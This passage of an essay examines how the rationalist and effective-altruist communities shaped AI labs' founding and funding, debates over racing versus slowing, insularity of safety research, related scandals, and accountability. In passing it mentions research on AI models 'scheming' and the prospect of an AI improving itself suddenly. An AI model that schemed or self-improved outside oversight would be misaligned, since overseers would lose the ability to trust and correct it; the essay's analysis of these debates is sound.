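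The community's role is clearest in the case of Anthropic. Dario Amodei had debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013 and advised Open Philanthropy in 2016. He and his sister Daniela, who married Karnofsky, left OpenAI with several colleagues to start the company, which they said would be more careful. Alexander wrote in 2022 that most of the money in its $580 million funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists. Landau-Taylor attributes $500 million of it, or 86 per cent, to Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX.

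It is less clear that founding Anthropic made AI arrive sooner, since its founders were already building large models at OpenAI. But they did add a competitor. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one and was holding it back, but this caution did not slow the industry because OpenAI expected a release anyway.

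| Event | Evidence that the community took part | Evidence that AI came sooner as a result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's first funding, 2010 | Strong: the Summit, Thiel and the introduction | Moderate: no other investor in sight, but founders already committed |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Moderate: the book and the conference, mixed with rivalry | Moderate: it ended the hope of a single careful leader |
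| Altman's tweet, 2023 | First-hand on OpenAI, from a man in a quarrel | Weak: an opinion about cause |
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Strong: founders, ideas and early money | Weak to moderate: the same people would have built models elsewhere |

### Landau-Taylor's case

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* pointed out that Landau-Taylor had long belonged to the wider rationalist community. This matters because his most damaging claim is that the community's leaders knew their campaign might inspire people to speed up AI research. He writes that in 2013 he asked two of them, including the head of MIRI, why the campaign would help despite that risk. Both knew the argument and agreed that it was plausible, but neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would be greater. This is one man's memory of private conversations, but the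 danger was obvious enough that it would be surprising if nobody had raised it.

He also describes practical help to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. From 2015 effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences, and they openly sent talented people to the companies until 2022. Yudkowsky could not have known in 2010 what Thiel's money would lead to, but the recruiting is harder to excuse because it was deliberate and continued for seven years while the companies' models improved.

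His main prediction is that governments will react as the entrepreneurs did. If campaigners convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, he expects the government to develop it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would move into military laboratories and keep talking about safety.

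The atomic bomb fits this pattern well, but "every" is too strong. American officials responded to recombinant DNA by attaching safety rules to research grants. Congress did not react as he predicted either when it became alarmed in September 2026, since the main bills would restrain AI companies. A president or a defence department might respond differently, so the prediction could still come true. That possibility is a good reason for campaigners to say exactly what they want a government to do, because a general alarm leaves officials free to choose their response.

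Landau-Taylor also doubts that delaying AGI is worthwhile. He believes that American institutions are getting less competent, so a worse government would have to deal with AGI if it arrived in 2032 instead of 2027. He also argues that because nobody knows when AGI is coming, an arbitrary delay is as likely to move it to a bad moment as to a good one. He thinks slowing down makes sense only for people who plan to take power themselves and need more time to do it.

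### Would it have come anyway?

The usual defence is that computing power and data were growing regardless of what anyone wrote on LessWrong. Events around DeepMind support this. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in the company, partly because he now found it too mainstream. A little over a year later, Google bought it for about $650 million, after Facebook had also tried to buy it. Page's father had been an early AI researcher, and Sutskever was working at Google before he joined OpenAI. These people could see that AI might be valuable without reading LessWrong.

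Many researchers did not need the prospect of power to motivate them either. Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Even if the technology would have been built anyway, it might have arrived later. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve just by getting larger, and it fell behind OpenAI. Amodei helped make OpenAI's language models larger, and without that work, plausibly nobody would have produced anything like ChatGPT so soon. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. A LessWrong reviewer of his book disagreed, because the book itself describes Altman and Musk starting the race for reasons unrelated to China.

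Nobody has a good estimate of how many years any speedup amounts to. Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence in 2043 and a year later expected it in 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He blamed OpenAI's work, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The twelve-year change doesn't measure acceleration, because forecasts also move when people learn about progress that has already happened, as many did when ChatGPT came out. One of Alexander's readers doubted that OpenAI had brought anything forward by more than a year.

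The warnings might have been worthwhile even if they sped up AI, provided they also produced enough safety research. As an invented example, suppose that without the warnings, 20 people would have worked on alignment from 2015 until AI arrived in 2040, for a total of 500 years of work. Suppose that with them, AI arrived in 2032 but 400 people worked on alignment, for a total of 6,800 years. If researchers can work in parallel, the warnings would have been well worth the lost time. But if the problem takes twenty years of steps that must be done in order, which Ord called serial depth, the 400 researchers would fail because they had only seventeen years, while the 20 might have succeeded in twenty-five.

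The same example answers part of Landau-Taylor's objection to delay. Alignment researchers can use extra years even if Congress wastes them, and he agrees that the danger is serious enough to justify technical research. A reply on the EA Forum copy of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* added that dangerous AI would probably do some limited damage first, and that slower development would leave more time to correct mistakes. Landau-Taylor's argument would succeed only if institutions were declining fast enough to cancel out the benefits of the research. He gives reasons to think they are declining but doesn't say how fast.

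### The companies' case for speed

People who founded or joined the companies also defended their choice by arguing that careful people should be in front. Alexander set out the longer arguments he thought they had in mind. In one, the careful companies are two years ahead of the careless ones and can use up that lead at any time by slowing down. Slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give researchers two more years with the models that matter, instead of two more years now with weak models that say rude things. The careful companies should therefore go at full speed until that point.

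Another argument is that if researchers find all the efficient methods early, the only way to build a much more capable AI will be to buy a much bigger computer, which is slow and easy to notice. If they hold back, a moderately superhuman AI might discover those methods itself and improve suddenly. A third argument is that faster progress now might cause a frightening but survivable accident years before the real danger, giving governments time to respond.

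Alexander was sceptical of all three arguments. OpenAI's leads had not lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to its best within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. Alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. All three arguments also rely on companies slowing down later, when their products are most lucrative.

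The argument about accidents looks better now than it did in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of incident it describes, and did make politicians pay attention. But the argument also requires enough time between the accident and the real danger, and no one yet knows how much there will be.

It is easier to show that safety-minded founders changed what companies study. In 2022 two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Alexander thought they did good work with models outsiders could not have used. OpenAI's charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The founders had less success with norms for releasing models. Companies were fairly cautious until ChatGPT, but Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers embraced it.

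### Why so few people fought the companies

In August 2022, Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* asked why people who feared AI were so friendly with those building it. He said he heard this question more than any other when he wrote about AI safety. As a comparison, he imagined Greta Thunberg getting bored and becoming a coal baron in a world where oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

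He answered that a campaign of shame would hurt only the companies that could be shamed, namely DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if they slowed down, Facebook would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he said were made up. He added that the companies paid for safety research and might accept rules they had helped to write. Most AI researchers were still neutral or friendly towards safety work, but if the community declared war on their profession, they might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim". When he asked specialists in AI policy what the plan was instead, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret.

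A reply on LessWrong, also called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, gave a simpler reason. Both groups wanted a technological utopia and thought AI was the best way to get there, while oilmen and environmentalists share no such hope. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan, strongly supported its decision to publish one and said so publicly.

Katja Grace challenged this attitude in December 2022 in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was struck that the community had the ambition to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, but thought it delusional to ask many people to stop building a dangerous one. She thought the first guess about whether slowing down was right should be "probably", and that people should at least think about it before giving up.

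She also questioned whether the situation was an arms race at all. In her simplest model, two rivals each own ten units of wealth, and building costs one. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. Each side then does better by building whatever the other does. If building is certain to destroy everyone, neither side should ever build. Grace then supposed that there is a 50 per cent chance of destruction if anyone builds. One side's average results are:

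| | The other side builds | The other side holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold off** | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone has an equal chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, for an average of −1. Each side's best choice is now to copy the other.

With the same payoffs, each side's best choice depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which beats holding off only if p is below 0.45. When the other side builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10p, compared with −10 for holding off, so joining in is better if p is below 0.9. Both sides therefore build if p is below 0.45, neither builds if it is above 0.9, and in between each wants to do whatever the other does. Grace stressed that her numbers were invented, and extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. But the model explains why Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster,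 and a founder who puts the risk at 10 per cent can agree about everything else and still disagree about racing.

Grace's evidence that people can resist a profitable technology was mixed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that economic incentives can be surprisingly weak, but they were much stronger for AI once investors had seen what ChatGPT could do.

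Opinion in the community moved quickly after that. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models and eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Yudkowsky called for a moratorium in *Time* that same month. Aaronson wrote in *Quips are what I've got* (2023) that many of his friends had signed the letter, but he wanted any shutdown to be "for a coherent reason". On the EA Forum, a commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the safety community had created the race, and another thought it was time for the community to put aside its close ties with the industry.

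### Anthropic in 2026

Alexander predicted in 2022 that it was "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic started building what it warned about. The company had answered such fears by promising to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if other companies did not. Amodei has since called for companies across the industry to limit how fast the most capable models advance.

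Grace's middle case shows how someone could hold both positions honestly. A company that thinks the risk is substantial, but not overwhelming, would hold off if its rivals did and build if they did not. Hassabis, who told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom", is in a similar position. But the reasoning is also convenient for a company with products to sell. Alexander had found the same argument for staying in front unconvincing three years earlier. Outsiders also cannot tell from a conditional promise whether a company would keep it. A unilateral promise was easier to check because people could see whether Anthropic had stopped.

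On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Three years earlier, Anthropic's leaders had signed the Center's warning about extinction. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the new statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the abandoned commitments. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some came from safety researchers who want Anthropic to stop, and others from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and have never liked the company's warnings.

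## Insularity, scandal and the right to steer

Some critics doubt Anthropic's promises. Others object more broadly to the rationalist community, which helped start the company. They say that a close-knit group will lose whatever trust it has earned because too few outsiders check its work, and that even a trustworthy group has no right to steer a technology that affects everyone.

### Who checks the work

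Academic scientists usually have to convince strangers, including anonymous reviewers and rivals looking for mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built a faster system of their own and lost some of that scrutiny. Government agencies fund little alignment research, so most non-profits depend on donors who already worry about AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had given more than $205 million in this area since January 2024. Donors from the same circle pay for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Transformer belongs to this network too, and the article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

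Safety researchers in the Bay Area often have close friends or partners at the organisations that fund them and at the companies they study, and some of them live together. People who spoke to Transformer said their colleagues generally handled these ties in good faith. The ties also save time. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to message someone he knew than to vet a stranger. But a researcher who thinks a friend's project is worthless has more to lose by saying so than an anonymous reviewer, especially if the same donor pays both friends.

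Many researchers post their results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a person needs "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. One reason researchers avoid academic venues is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed other reasons that researchers outside universities had given him, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

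Researchers who study language processing complain that this insularity leads newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts, to keep reinventing methods that academics already have. Another group of researchers compared recent studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which confirmation bias led scientists astray. These critics noted that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected superintelligence soon, had written most of the scheming papers. The critics took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence of it.

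A calculation shows why Hanson wanted to know how many of the people worried about AI had the same reasons. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and then learns that it is endorsed by five researchers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they reached their views independently, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and she can be almost 99 per cent confident. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, she should be only 70 per cent confident. She cannot tell from a list of their names whether they reached their views independently.

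Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described the field's overlapping communities as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They qualitatively analyzed online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who gets both her ideas and her friends from the same community at every stage. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

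This is a plausible account of how people enter the field, but it doesn't show whether the community's claims are right. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they could not show that AI safety is unusually insular. Their article appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors told Hendrix (2024) that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors thought reviewers elsewhere had discouraged criticism of powerful people in computing. That may be true, but a group that had cut itself off from criticism might give the same explanation.

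Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. With 1,233 safety specialists and 1,003 ethics specialists, choosing co-authors at random from both groups would have produced a figure of about 50 per cent. The ethics specialists were nearly as insular as the safety specialists, with 68.2 per cent of their collaborations inside their own field compared with 73.5 per cent. These figures exclude LessWrong posts and include many safety researchers with no connection to the rationalists.

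Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for outside scrutiny. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or test of its central claim. The sample is tiny. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random ten would contain no such paper about 6 per cent of the time. A new paper also cannot cite a replication that nobody has had time to carry out, although it could cite an outside audit.

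Several readers of Transformer thought its criticism was out of date. One pointed out that most MATS participants publish at mainstream conferences, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another said that organisations now try to recruit well outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, for instance by advertising on LinkedIn. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed that the field hurries and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

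People in an insular community can still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 specialists, asking them to give their own views instead of deferring to other people's, and they were more divided on important questions than an outsider might guess. The charge of insularity is therefore stronger when it concerns money, friendships and places to publish than when it implies that everyone thinks alike.

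### FTX, OpenAI and the Zizians

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried funded research on AI and the long-term future through the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. This was especially embarrassing for effective altruists, who prided themselves on assessing charities carefully but had misjudged one of their biggest donors.

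The scandal did not end the movement's influence. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had begun her study because of the fund, wondering what a tight-knit community with well-placed members would do with so much new money. Some computer science professors had used the fund's grants to take a term off teaching without looking into the cause behind them. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their work would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

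The dispute at OpenAI damaged the movement differently. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications." Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, but many commentators had already blamed effective altruism. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they had not explained their decision well enough for staff or investors to support it.

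For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with connections to groups around the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of them personally, so they spoke more candidly than they would to most reporters, but Brennan was also less detached. Brennan thinks the community as a whole works well, but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have hurt nobody. The best known, a loose group of vegan anarchists called the Zizians, is linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, some people came to believe in demons, and feuding factions broke it apart. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, was accused of rape.

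Most of Brennan's interviewees thought beliefs were the main cause of such groups, while academics often explain them by isolation and manipulation. According to Brennan, the Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory on which a person should always escalate in response to a threat. The rule has some of the appeal of taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because if other people can predict how someone will respond, a person who always fights back should receive fewer threats. But the rule is disastrous against anyone it fails to deter, such as a police officer. Manipulation cannot easily explain every case, since the man accused of murdering the main witness against several Zizians seems to have had little contact with their alleged leader beyond reading her blog.

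Brennan traces part of the danger to two habits that rationalists admire: acting on all the implications of a belief, and pursuing a goal even when that means breaking with convention. The same habits helped members respond early to the coronavirus and to AI. But because similar thinking led some people badly wrong, the early warnings aren't proof that the community's way of thinking is generally reliable. Brennan also found that groups tended to stay healthy when they were learning to program, building things or writing papers for general readers, and to go wrong when they analysed each other's minds for many hours at a time. If so, the community needs contact with the outside world for its members' sake as well as its reputation.

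Some press coverage has tied the killings to the community's main cause. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) described stopping AI as the Zizians' one shared mission. Brennan's account gives their decision theory a much larger role, and the group had fallen out with the main rationalist organisations long before the killings. The story will probably stay in the news. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that Ziz LaSota would defend herself in a gun case. Such coverage may well make readers trust MIRI less, though the crimes are no evidence about how AI will behave.

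### Why seeking influence provokes resistance

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought the movement would have met hostility even without any scandals. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. People who want to protect humanity may raise money, court officials and hire people who agree with them, just as people who want to rule it may. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart, so they look at who is gaining power. Ngo thought this was sensible, since people who want power often invent good reasons for having it.

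His other examples included recruiting students, keeping research secret and trying to control which values AI systems learn. He acknowledged that nobody can achieve anything without seeking some power, but thought the AI safety community did so more than most advocacy groups. Its members judge actions by their results, believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and focus on elites. In response, critics have attacked the community's dependence on billionaires, journalists have written about it as a conspiracy, and accelerationists have campaigned for AI models that anyone can download.

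Ngo was most worried about a vicious circle. People who think it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will try to control anyone they think is unreasonable and might spoil their plan. The people they try to control will resist, which will make the planners more anxious and more controlling. He advised the planners to aim for contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates, and recommended informing the public and finding ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. He also thought it was becoming less important for officials to be worried about AI already, and more important for them to be competent, because worry would spread as the technology improved.

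Some readers objected that no single community existed, since MIRI and the team that runs LessWrong were quite separate from Open Philanthropy, and Yoshua Bengio did not belong with either. Another reader wanted a rigorous comparison with other movements, such as the campaign against climate change. Ngo answered that going to one networking event is not power-seeking, but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to powerful people is. The distinction is fair, but he had only an impression, not a measurement, that AI safety sought power more than other causes did. Ngo agreed that AI companies also seek a great deal of power, and said this was a big reason the public distrusts them.

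Some of what he expected has happened. Worry about AI spread as it improved, and people with far more political experience joined the struggle over who controls it. The industry's political committees look like the resistance he described, but companies would probably have fought expensive rules no matter who proposed them. The failed dismissal of Altman fits his argument better, because the directors had formal power but little support.

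A later reviewer on LessWrong thought Ngo's advice was almost irrelevant because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties, however cooperative its advocates are. AI has not yet divided them, since its critics come from both.

*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a LessWrong reply to another of Ngo's posts, criticised him from the opposite direction. Its author took him to mean that money and power had undermined the community's norms and that it should improve them, and objected that this would mean turning inwards just as politicians were becoming willing to act. Researchers could keep their high standards while others dealt with insurers, regulators and veterans of the nuclear industry. The author argued that even a flawed regulator affects the world more than a blog post written under better norms. Outsiders can also challenge a regulator more easily than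 a forum whose norms bind only its members, because they can sue the regulator or elect people who will change it.

### Absurd ideas and hidden premises

On 17 September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, two writers outside the rationalist community asked what its prominence meant. One was Josh Marshall, who admitted that he lacked the background to judge the dangers. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he noted that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles. Marshall considered the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". He was troubled that so many people who predicted disaster held them, but he warned against concluding that AI must therefore be safe. This is a sensible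 position for someone who can't assess the arguments, because it gives the community's word less weight without assuming that its warnings are wrong.

The other was the blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends in the community for nearly twenty years. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) wrote about an "EA formation" that includes rationalism, effective altruism, research on existential risk and parts of the AI industry. He thought its aims were mostly good, but he complained that its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. They will lower a probability from 80 to 60 per cent without asking what counts as valuable, which futures matter, or who is entitled to set the priorities. He thought this failing would be minor in a school of philosophy but was a reason for checks and balances in a movement that directs careers and large sums of money.

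Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 calculation about when to do safety research is a fair test of this complaint. He hesitated to trust either of his models, so at least one member of the community had such doubts. But in both models he took for granted that the goal was to reduce existential risk and that researchers at one Oxford institute could supply the numbers.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its harshest critics, went further in the discussion with Hendrix. Torres called the movement's vision of the future "a kind of tyranny", because a few people, mostly white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, had designed it for everyone else. This objection has some force, because applying the definition of existential risk requires somebody to decide which of humanity's prospects matter. Torres argued that influential writers in the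 movement would consider it a catastrophe if people never used technology to become something other than human.

The objection applies more to some plans than to others. Yudkowsky's 2011 plan to build the AI himself would have meant choosing its goals on behalf of people who had never heard of him. MIRI's later proposal for an international halt requires much less agreement about what a good future looks like, but it would still affect everyone, including patients who might have benefited from medical discoveries it delayed.

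### Persuading and deciding

Defenders reply that the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. People also raised the concern before the rationalists did, and even before I. J. Good did in 1964. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. Today Hinton, Bengio and many AI researchers outside the community share the concern. Their agreement is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but someone can do so and still reject MIRI's remedy.

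The community has also sought most of its influence by arguing in public. Yudkowsky put his reasons online, where anyone could criticize them, and nobody had to obey him. Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and Vermont's voters can remove him. Critics say the campaign has been less open than this suggests. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on the movement's forums advise each other to omit or play down a project's links to effective altruism. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors of the *First Monday* issue, said that non-profits connected with effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

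In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that donors pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential figures in AI come from AI safety. She thought readers could mistake a minority view for a consensus. Paying for access and publicity is ordinary politics and doesn't make an argument wrong, but it does make the argument's prominence poor evidence of its quality. Ahmed proposed that policymakers should listen to experts on the social effects of AI, who are also unelected, at least as much as to technical experts.

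The simplest defence is that someone had to begin. In 2005 the few people who worried about superhuman AI had nobody to ask for a mandate, and if they had waited for one, they would have said nothing. That was a good reason to raise the alarm, but it doesn't give the people who raised it any special authority over what happens next.

Much of the disagreement about legitimacy comes from treating persuasion and decision-making as the same thing. Nobody needs permission to write essays or brief a senator who is free to ignore the advice, but people who choose an AI model's values or decide whether to release it are deciding for others who cannot refuse. Rationalists who founded or joined AI companies therefore have more to justify than those who stayed on LessWrong. The same standard applies equally to founders who have never worried about AI risk.

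### What accountability would require

The right safeguards depend on how much power someone has.

| Form of influence | Who can stop it now | What would make it more accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing arguments | Readers can ignore them | Disclosure of funding and close personal ties |
| Making grants | The donor | Published reasons and reviewers from outside the field |
| Paying for government fellows | Officials can turn them down | A public record of who pays and what the fellows work on |
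| Running an AI company | Directors, investors and sometimes governments | Outside inspection and rules the company cannot waive |

Readers should not have to depend on each organisation's own standards to learn who paid for what. When Ahmed presented her research at Princeton, a philosopher asked whether the community had anything like the disclosures that accompany research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed thought its habits were closer to the opposite. Her view is too sweeping, since Transformer names its main funder and Open Philanthropy published a long account of its doubts about MIRI.

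Independent checking is harder to arrange. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification, with four levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous or commercially secret. The code would make it easier for outsiders to inspect the evidence behind a claim, though it would not certify any AI system as safe. A group that adopted it alone would fall behind faster rivals, so funders, conferences or companies would probably have to require it of everyone.

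Researchers who expect superhuman AI within two years may feel that they cannot wait for reviewers. They can publish immediately and let other people check the work afterwards. Donors could pay for the checking. A twentieth of the $205 million that Coefficient Giving had given, about $10 million, could have paid for many attempts to find mistakes in the field's most influential results. The checkers should preferably be strangers who do not depend on the same donors for their next grant.

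Neither disclosure nor checking gives the public a say. Metcalf, who studies public participation in AI, noted that established ways of consulting people work best with particular communities, whereas companies offer the same AI model to the whole world. He and his co-authors did not claim to have solved this. Legislatures are the most obvious substitute, because they can hear from the rationalists, the companies and the critics of both, and voters can replace their members. An international agreement of the kind MIRI wants would need the consent of many governments, which makes it much harder to achieve than a plan one company can carry out alone, but easier to defend to the people it would affect. However, some of those governments are not democratic, and most of the world's people cannot vote in either of the countries that lead in AI.
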